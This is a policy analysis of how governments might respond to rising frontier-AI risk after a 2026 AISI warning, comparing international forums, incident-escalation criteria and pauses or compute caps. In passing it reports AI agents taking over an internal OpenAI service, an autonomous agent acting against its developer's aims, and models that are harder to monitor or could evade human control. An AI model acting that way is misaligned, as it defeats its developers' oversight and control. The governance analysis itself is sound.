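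The independence of the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two anonymous former officials who say the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent director, its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, and it has stopped publishing its findings on AI systems. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress those findings to please the technology industry.

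Others quoted in the story argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Influence matters, because a warning achieves little if nobody in power listens to it. But the centre could brief the White House and still publish its results. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre's arrangement suggests a division of work in which officials would decide whether the evidence meets the trigger and announce their finding, and ministers would decide how to respond. Ministers could still decline to act, but they would have to defend that choice publicly instead of asking for a different finding. AISI is part of a government department, so it would need a written guarantee to have the same protection.

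Officials and companies also have to know what the trigger is. In August the White House told a few companies that it would not publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that other firms would not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about. Governments may have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them. Hiding the test result that would trigger action is much harder to justify, because outsiders could not then tell whether the government applied the same standard to every company.

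An independent assessor cannot declare anything about a model it has not seen. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI.

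AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the request did not end its access. But because that access is voluntary, another government can delay any British trigger that depends on AISI's results. If Washington asks for a delay every time, the delay is almost no evidence of how dangerous a particular model is. A British trigger should therefore specify what happens when there is no result. If AISI has not tested a model within, say, 30 days of its release, the government could assume that it is at least as capable as the strongest model AISI has tested. That assumption would do little harm if it proved wrong, and it would give the developer a reason to seek a test.

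Assessors also need to see more than the finished model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need greater access as models become more sophisticated. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, METR was free to say so and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. A government could require the same terms for any assessor whose findings can set off a trigger.

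## Choosing the forum for a heightened risk

A government that concludes the risk has risen must then decide where to take the problem. It can go to its own parliament, a small group of ministers, one other government or every government at once, and the choice affects who has to act and how soon. Britain publicly chose the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took AISI's warning there that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

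### AISI's letter and what Burnham added

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They believed this but remained "highly uncertain". The next day, Burnham read their conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. His office published the AISI letter that afternoon and his own, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), that evening.

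Much of the evidence on the pace of AI development came from outside AISI. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on the German blog ai-monitor, lists METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, as well as figures from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, says its researchers direct nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses agents, not how much useful research they produce. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, its first model to get that rating. AISI's own tests mostly measured how well people and other AI systems can monitor a model. An official who already knew the published figures should therefore not have counted the letter as independent evidence that progress had sped up.

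AISI's conclusion goes further than these observations, since it depends on fast progress continuing and on safety methods failing to keep up. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote of these methods that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". That was equally true a year earlier, but the more capable systems may now arrive sooner. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, adds that progress could also slow down.

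Burnham added the term "tipping point", which means a threshold beyond which a change drives itself. The conclusion he read out compares two speeds and names no threshold. He told MPs that the world was already at a tipping point, while the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the world as approaching one. News agencies also disagree about who said that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes those words to AISI, while ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes them to Burnham. He was probably quoting the letter. If so, those words are a technical judgement by people who test the models, and deserve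 more weight than a politician's summary.

Burnham also cited evidence of a different danger, AI-assisted cyberattacks. He said there had been more of them in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. His office was more cautious about that attack, saying its speed and nature suggested the use of AI and that investigations were continuing. These attacks are evidence of misuse, but they have little bearing on whether people can control AI that builds its own successors. The two problems may need different forums.

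AISI's letter made Burnham's plan for a global AI agreement more urgent, but he had already chosen the G20 as the forum. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that he planned to use Britain's turn as chair in 2027 to broker the agreement. AI had not been a priority for him shortly before he took office in July, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*.

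Greater urgency is a good reason to reconsider the choice of forum. Burnham wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027, but he admitted to MPs that the world could not wait that long to act.

### Five tests for a forum

A forum needs to include the states and companies that control the risk, and these differ from one risk to another. A handful of American companies are closest to automating their own research, Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and suppliers in many countries sell DNA. A forum that suits one of these problems could therefore be almost useless for another.

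Speed is how soon a forum can reach its first useful decision, which may come long before a final agreement. The ability to handle secrets matters because companies hold much of the best evidence, and a forum that cannot protect that evidence will have to work from redacted reports. Power to bind means a participant who breaks a commitment faces a real penalty. Legitimacy is the willingness of people outside the forum to accept the result, which affects whether they comply and whether the agreement survives a change of government.

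The table applies these tests to seven possible forums. The entries are rough judgements, and several depend on the state of relations between governments.

| Forum | Who takes part | Speed | Secrets | Power to bind | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator or legislature | One state and the companies under its law | Days for an emergency order, years for a law | Good for a regulator, poor for a legislature | Strong at home | Strong at home, weak abroad |
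| Security committee of ministers | One government | Days | Very good | Mainly its own departments | Limited, because it meets in private |
| Network of AI institutes | Technical staff from allied states, without China | Weeks | Fairly good | None | Technical authority only |
| Direct US–China talks | The home states of nearly all frontier developers | Weeks or years | Good | Whatever both sides accept | Weak in other countries |
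| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies | Already signed | Unproven | None | Limited |
| G20 | All the leading AI states | One leaders' summit a year | Poor | None | Fairly broad |
| United Nations | Nearly every state | Usually years | Poor | Treaties bind states that ratify them | Broadest |

### Acting within one country

National action is much more powerful in Washington than in London, because most frontier developers are American. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring a licence before release. The executive branch can move faster than Congress. The White House's "SI Force", a task force on superintelligence, has given frontier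 developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Requiring a licence only for release would miss much of the danger AISI described. According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, companies use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester or customer sees them, and may never release some of them. A company could therefore build several generations of self-improving AI without applying for a licence. To cover this risk, a law would have to apply when a company begins using a model for research.

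Britain has less control over foreign companies, but a British law could still make access to the UK market depend on cooperation with AISI, which has no statutory power to demand a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The drawback of waiting is that Parliament is the only forum where Britain can impose duties without another government's consent. Ministers could draft the law during the G20 negotiations and decide later whether to pass it.

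Parliament is also poorly placed to examine the evidence directly. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September that it had asked to meet AISI in July and had received confirmation only that week. A legislature can question ministers publicly, as the Liaison Committee did, but is a bad place to respond to a danger that could change within weeks.

The Cabinet committee on AI that Burnham announced on 30 November fills some of this gap. Burnham will chair it, so it can settle disputes between departments quickly. Ministers can also discuss intelligence there that they could not share with Parliament. However, the committee is responsible for the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, so it may find reasons to delay a costly response, particularly if the evidence is secret. People are more likely to notice such a delay if the government publishes AISI's advice,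 as Burnham did in November.

### Small international groups

An international network of AI institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. It could agree on test methods quickly, because its members already work on them. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. But the institutes cannot give companies orders, China was not a founding member, and Britain's access to American models depends partly on the White House. The network would be most useful if it did the technical work for another forum, giving ministers results they all accept.

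Direct talks between the United States and China would include the two governments with authority over nearly every frontier developer. The two governments could also discuss a narrow subject privately. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although the two countries agreed on little else about AI. They might reach a similar understanding to warn each other if an AI system escaped control, since neither would gain from mistaking an escape for an attack by the other.

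Conditions for a larger deal look poor. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart, and ABC News reports that President Trump treats winning the AI race against China as a top priority. Other countries would also have little say in the deal. Manthorpe describes the alarm among AI experts outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model. Other countries would have good reason to fear a deal that let two governments decide who could use the strongest systems.

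France, by contrast, brought in companies as well as states. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

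The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and each company can decide when outside testing is appropriate. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because it gives other developers a chance to check for the same fault. Its value depends on details such as how soon a company must send an alert and who receives it. The signatories could settle these details without waiting for the absent countries, and a record of prompt alerts would give those countries a better reason to join than another declaration would.

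### The G20 and the United Nations

The G20 has most of the states that matter for frontier AI, including the United States, China and the members of the EU. As chair, Britain can put AI at the top of the agenda for a year. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Burnham is seeking agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Almost any government could accept these as general aims. It will be harder for Britain to get agreement on what a developer must report, who may inspect it and what happens if it refuses.

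Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to the plan. The headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which, unlike the G20, could proceed without the states that object. Britain would move faster but might lose the United States and China, the two governments it most needs.

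Trump's position leaves some room for incident alerts and shared tests, but very little for an international body that could block an American model. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the global rules Burnham was seeking in September, though Burnham announced at the same time that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

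An early test will come in mid-December, when G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami. The United States chairs the group this year, and its announced themes are cutting regulation, securing affordable energy, and new technologies. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion at the meeting. The standards fit the technology theme, but binding ones would conflict with the American aim of cutting regulation. If the leaders agree only to let officials continue the discussion, Britain will still have a year to work on the details. If the United States refuses even that, Britain should start building a smaller group at once.

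The United Nations offers the widest membership. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That deadline falls in the same month as Burnham's summit, so the two efforts could support each other or compete for the same negotiators. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to carry the proposal forward. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them, so in practice a UN framework would need the support of the same two governments as a G20 compact.

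### How urgency changes the choice

The more acute a risk is, the stronger the case for a small forum that can act soon. Suppose a small group of states could, in three months, reach an agreement covering 60% of the risk, while a broad treaty would take two years and cover 95%. Suppose also that each would halve the risk it covered, and that the risk is spread evenly over time. The table shows how much of the total risk each approach would remove.

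| Period in which the risk falls | Small agreement only | Broad treaty only | Small agreement, then broad treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 26% | 0% | 26% |
| 5 years | 29% | 29% | 39% |
| 10 years | 29% | 38% | 43% |

If the danger comes within two years, the broad treaty arrives too late to help. Over ten years, it does better than the small agreement despite its slow start. Starting small and expanding later does best, but only if the small agreement does not discourage other countries from joining later. In the ten-year case, starting small is still better than waiting for the broad treaty unless it has more than about a 38% chance of preventing that treaty. In the five-year case, starting small does no worse than waiting, even if it makes the broad treaty impossible.

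These figures are invented, and they leave out some drawbacks of a small forum. Countries that had no part in an agreement may refuse to enforce it, and companies may move work to those countries. A group dominated by the current leaders in AI may also look like an attempt to keep out competitors. Britain could reduce these problems by publishing the conditions for joining, giving other states the safety information they need, and ending the arrangement on a set date unless a wider group renews it.

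Some people think that only a broad treaty can work, because one developer outside it could cause a catastrophe. A developer that accepts limits may also fall behind one that does not, so each will wait for the others to act first. This argument is strongest for self-improving AI, where a short lead might grow quickly, and for open-weight models, since one company can make a dangerous model available everywhere.

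But an agreement can still be worthwhile if one developer refuses to join. If each of ten developers independently creates a 1% risk of catastrophe in a year, the total risk is nearly 10%. An agreement that removed the risk from nine of them would leave 1%. Even if the tenth expanded and tripled its risk, the total would be 3%. The objection holds only if the holdout would take over nearly all of the dangerous work or was the most dangerous developer to begin with.

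The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how much risk a treaty covers. A treaty with 150 members but without the United States and China would cover far less frontier AI development than a deal between those two alone. Wide membership matters more once the ability to build dangerous systems has spread. In hacking, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, so a bilateral agreement would need to restrict the publication of such models or add members quickly.

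The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how a small agreement can expand. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and every UN member later joined. It restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join. Advanced computer chips might provide similar leverage over AI developers, but only if the states that control their supply took part.

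Broad agreements can be quick. Governments agreed on an early-warning convention within five months of Chernobyl, partly because a duty to warn neighbours required little of them. Nearly every country could join a similar warning system for AI while a smaller group negotiates limits on the most dangerous AI development.

Any limits would also need inspection. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, rivals would not have to trust one another's promises. But inspection could expose technical secrets, and a leak becomes more likely as more governments see the results. To reduce that risk, a small team of inspectors could tell a large membership only whether each developer had complied.

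### When an incident needs an international response

A standing forum also needs a rule for deciding which events to take up. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, which assessors apply in order. An incident leads to escalation if governments need to coordinate a response, or to an alert if they should share information or offer help. Otherwise, the assessors discard it.

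Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls into an excluded area, such as military use. They then escalate three kinds of event immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights; and loss of control by the developer. Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for this: there may be little time to intervene, the harm could be severe and irreversible, and there may be no single organisation that sees both the cause and the result. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which even one case of smallpox must be reported.

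For other incidents, assessors check whether several events share a cause and should count as one. They then rate the harm on a five-level scale. Harm at level 4 or 5 leads to escalation if containing it requires cross-border cooperation. The remaining criteria cover irreversible damage that affects other countries and near misses that reveal a fault elsewhere. A near miss normally leads to an alert.

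Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria by working through ten incidents and asking what the evidence would have shown at different times. They also varied the facts to see what would change the outcome. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage operation, a mass of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots. Two warranted alerts, and three warranted no international response. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear.

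The results are less reassuring for catastrophic risk. The assessors discarded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, and issued only an alert for an autonomous agent that had acted against its developer's aims. Discarding the ricin case could be correct if AI gave the plotters no real help, but officials may need weeks to establish that. For weapons cases, reasonable suspicion that AI was involved should be enough to pass the opening test, since governments could withdraw the alarm later with little harm.

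The deepfake and chatbot cases exposed a different weakness. Both scored level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical definitions. Escalation seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement of the combined harm, so another team might have decided differently. The same researchers designed and applied the criteria, and nobody had an agreed list of correct answers. The exercise was therefore good for finding gaps, but it could not measure how often the criteria would fail.

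Existing laws set very different thresholds. Gomez and colleagues note that California's SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, which excludes many serious events. The EU's rules on digital disruption in finance use several lower thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a disruption of over 24 hours, and require firms to add up related incidents. Numerical thresholds like these are easier to apply quickly than legal questions such as whether an AI system has infringed fundamental rights.

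An early trigger could have helped in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had earlier discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. If that counted as loss of control by the developer, a duty to escalate immediately would have given other governments and companies up to six days' warning, provided OpenAI had recognised what the discovery meant and known whom to tell. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems and came to light only through national intelligence and journalism. A forum that relied entirely on company reports would miss these campaigns.

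AISI's letter would not have met any of these incident criteria, because it described a trend. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Governments could treat the pace of AI research the same way, though the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that experts have not agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. A doubling is a reasonable starting point for closer monitoring, since Anthropic already uses it as a threshold. The G20 could agree that any developer reaching that threshold must brief the governments concerned within days, long before leaders meet in November 2027.

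## Matching the response to what has changed

A government's response has to act on the part of the risk that has changed. That part may be one of the four components (capability, access, intent or tendency to harm, and weakness of defences) or warning time, which is the interval between the first sign of a danger and the harm. A measure aimed at the wrong part can be expensive and leave the country no safer.

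In the invented power-grid example, someone published a copy of the model without its safeguards, which gave 1,000 people access to it and raised the yearly risk from 1% to about 5%. Suppose the government now makes every developer of a closed model block all hacking requests. The risk stays at 5%, because attackers can use the published copy. If the government instead helps grid operators cut the share of attacks that get through from one in 40 to one in 80, the risk falls to about 2.5%. Preventing publication would have kept the risk at 1%, but the copy is already public.

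Wider access to a model calls for control over its release beforehand and better defences afterwards. If a model becomes more capable while its developer still controls it, the developer should test it and strengthen its safeguards before anyone relies on it. If safeguards have weakened, the developer should repair them or hold the model back. When warning time shrinks, governments have to prepare earlier or slow development down, because patching networks does not give ministers more time to decide.

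### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, distinguish three stages at which a government can act: when an AI system first shows an ability, when people put it to use, and when it changes society. They place security measures at the first stage. They write that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens "is concerning when it exists, not when it is commercially available". They place help for workers at the last stage, because officials can observe lost jobs and falling wages.

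Suppose a law requires outside testing for biological dangers once a model has ten million users. A company builds a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and its own researchers use it for eight months before release. The law requires no test during those months, although a thief could steal the model at any time.

Paying for a response before AI has had the effects it is meant to address wastes money. AI systems passed professional examinations years ago, but Sarma and colleagues cite Danish research that found minimal economic effects through early 2024. A government that started paying unemployment support when a model passed a law exam would have paid people who still had jobs. It would still have needed to prepare, because retraining programmes and benefit systems take years to set up.

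Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as automatic trip wires. AI has crossed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody could fully foresee. This is a good objection to triggers that automatically impose expensive measures, but a much weaker one to triggers that only require officials to hold a review, since an unnecessary review takes only a few weeks' work.

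### Six responses and what they cost

The table lists six responses, roughly from the least to the most restrictive. The entries are rough judgements.

| Response | What it acts on | Main cost | Time needed | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Warning time | Staff, and companies' time | Weeks if companies cooperate | Yes, but it loses the later data |
| Hardening services | Defences | Staff, and outages from faulty updates | Hours for one flaw, years for old systems | Yes, with little reason to |
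| Compulsory incident reports | Warning time and safeguards | Small, mostly paperwork | Usually a year or more for a law | Yes |
| Compulsory outside testing | Capability, tendency to harm and safeguards | Skilled testers, and later releases | Months to build the tests, longer for a law | Yes |
| Emergency plans | Size of the harm | Officials' and operators' time | Months | Yes |
| Limits or pauses on development | Capability and warning time | Delayed benefits, and ground lost to rivals | Days for one company, years for a treaty | Yes, but a lost lead may not return |

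Closer monitoring is worth having even if a government has not decided whether to limit AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on development needs such records, because without them a company could do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Sorting the jobs is the hardest step, since some safety research also makes models more capable.

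Hardening works against attackers whichever AI model they use. The NCSC found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, which is strong evidence for hardening. But hardening matters most in old systems that operators cannot easily replace or switch off, and those systems also take the longest to harden.

Compulsory incident reports cost little, but companies cannot report what they have not noticed. Anthropic did not discover one model's January break-in until August, and did not disclose it until September. A duty to report within days would have removed most of the delay between discovery and disclosure, but it would not have led Anthropic to discover the break-in any sooner. A reporting law therefore also needs to require monitoring.

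The main continuing work in outside testing is building new tests. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, and the first models to complete it did so almost every time. Testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes that governments be able to block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release. These powers would cover the eight months that a trigger based on user numbers misses.

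### Planning for an emergency

An emergency plan can limit the harm from an incident, though it does not make one less likely, and officials can write one without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Ordinary procedures may be too slow for incidents involving AI agents. In the Argentine attack, an agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, which is less time than many governments need to assemble the right people. After the Hugging Face break-in ended, a week passed before OpenAI told the company where the attack had probably come from.

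A plan should therefore start with a list of people at each developer, cloud company and essential service whom officials can reach at any hour, and should name who can order a shutdown. If the agent runs on a closed model, the model's developer can stop it. Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, so responders would have to ask cloud companies to cut off the machines running it, while hospitals and utilities disconnect their networks and work by hand.

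Stopping the agent may not end the incident, because other agents can use what it left online, as happened in AISI's tests. Responders should cancel stolen logins and look for anything the agent left online before they reconnect anything. Drills would show whether staff can do this within hours and run the services by hand until they finish.

### Britain hardens its defences

Britain announced defence measures against AI risks on 12 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots had used frontier AI to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and the government would extend the programme. The NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government would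 also look at near-miss reporting and at changing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI, including systems that evade human control.

Only the first of these was already reducing risk. The others were commitments to plan or to consider legislation, so an official should not yet count them as defences.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had made the case for this approach two weeks earlier. Narayan said that the risks had grown and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Narayan was most concerned about cyberattacks, but also about biochemical risks and models that go beyond their instructions. Narayan thought the argument for an existential threat required a chain of reasoning with some very demanding steps.

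In a speech on the day of the announcement, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan argued that laws need institutions able to enforce them. Early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan also said that Britain could not be "an isolated island" because capable models were being distributed openly.

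Hardening suits the evidence available that autumn, when attackers were using AI to exploit long-known flaws. It is a much weaker response to the loss of control that AISI's November letter warned about. A well-defended hospital is safer from an escaped AI agent, but its defences cannot stop the agent from escaping from an American company.

In the October announcement, Narayan told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. This leaves a similar gap, because a company could follow the advice exactly and still have an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

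### The change of tone in Washington

The American government has far more power over frontier developers, but its president has been less willing to say there is a problem. In September, Donald Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and warned that controlling the pace of American research would give China a significant advantage, as Ahmed reports. In October he announced a task force on superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By November, when he spoke to foreign leaders, he accepted that AI needed careful management but still opposed robust regulation.

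The change in tone is weak evidence about the risk, because public pressure could have caused it as easily as new intelligence could. The administration's actions are more informative. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says its Accord on Super Intelligence supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. These measures improve warning time but do not limit what a company may build.

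The administration opposes regulation but has still intervened, as it did in June with its order on two of Anthropic's models. It seems to prefer case-by-case decisions to standing rules. That lets it respond quickly to a known danger, but developers have little idea what would lead the government to stop them. The task force's 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors will be a useful test, especially if a developer misses it.

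### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

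The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the estimate assumes the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff and AI agents can still test new algorithms, prepare data and improve existing models, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

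Two or three days is a reasonable estimate of how much the delay slows AI, but Anthropic's main purpose was to improve its safeguards. Six weeks may be enough to make a model's weights much harder to steal, and the company could show what it achieved by letting outsiders test its security before and after the delay. Without such evidence, outsiders cannot rule out the suggestion, made by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, that Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Verified records of computing use would help settle this.

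Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much such waits would delay two milestones if developers applied them throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
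|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can exceed the waiting period because each new model has to wait, but it stays modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. They note that in September Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". Like Lifland, Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

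All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research works. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the same model and assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a measured gain has real value. That change alone moves the white-collar milestone from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month shift that is far larger than the effect of any of these waiting periods. The comparison between policies is probably more reliable than the dates, because the finding that a wait of a few weeks has a small effect depends mainly on research continuing during the wait.

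### What a coordinated pause would change

When one company stops development, its rivals may soon reach the same ability. Suppose three American developers would build a dangerous model in 12, 14 and 15 months, and a Chinese developer in 20. The table shows how long completely stopping their development would delay the first such model anywhere.

| Who stops | 6-month stop | 12-month stop |
|---|---|---|
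| Leading developer only | 2 months | 2 months |
| All three American developers | 6 months | 8 months |
| All four developers | 6 months | 12 months |

In this example, an American agreement captures the full benefit of a short pause, but a long pause would need China to join. The figures leave out any effect that a pause in one country would have on the other. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and could use it to speed up research later. That advantage would shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not.

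A coordinated measure can also limit the research that continued during Anthropic's delay. Larsen and Dean propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on capabilities research from January 2027. That would be a cut of more than three-quarters for the company in their illustration. They roughly estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to make AI safe, and would use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement.

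*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap on AI R&D compute is about as good as a long waiting period before deployment, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, so the post favours using both.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some support for limits on computing power. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. If that held for hacking, task length would double every 9.4 months instead of every 4.7, and would grow about 2.4-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold. But METR thinks AI's own contribution caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so the model may overstate what limiting computing power would achieve now.

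Slowing AI development reduces risk only if people use the extra time well, and developers can also do more safety research without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Each figure is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. A government that accepts Gan's assumptions could get most of the benefit without a pause, but customers would have slower or scarcer services.

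### Bans, binding standards and restraint

People who want to ban superintelligence argue that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, and that a mistake with a system far more capable than its overseers might be permanent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough because the driver has no idea where the edge is. A ban would still let people use today's AI, so they would lose much less than if they gave up the technology altogether.

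Others would delay superintelligence rather than ban it permanently. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay it until 2040. Lifland would pause capabilities research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race ahead anyway, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

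The case for a ban would weaken if safety methods developed on weaker models kept working on much stronger ones, and outside testers could predict when those methods would fail. AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor strengthens the case. The case would also weaken if inspectors in a trial could not find hidden training runs, because the most careful developers might then be the only ones to obey. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a country could stop and then have to resume from a worse position.

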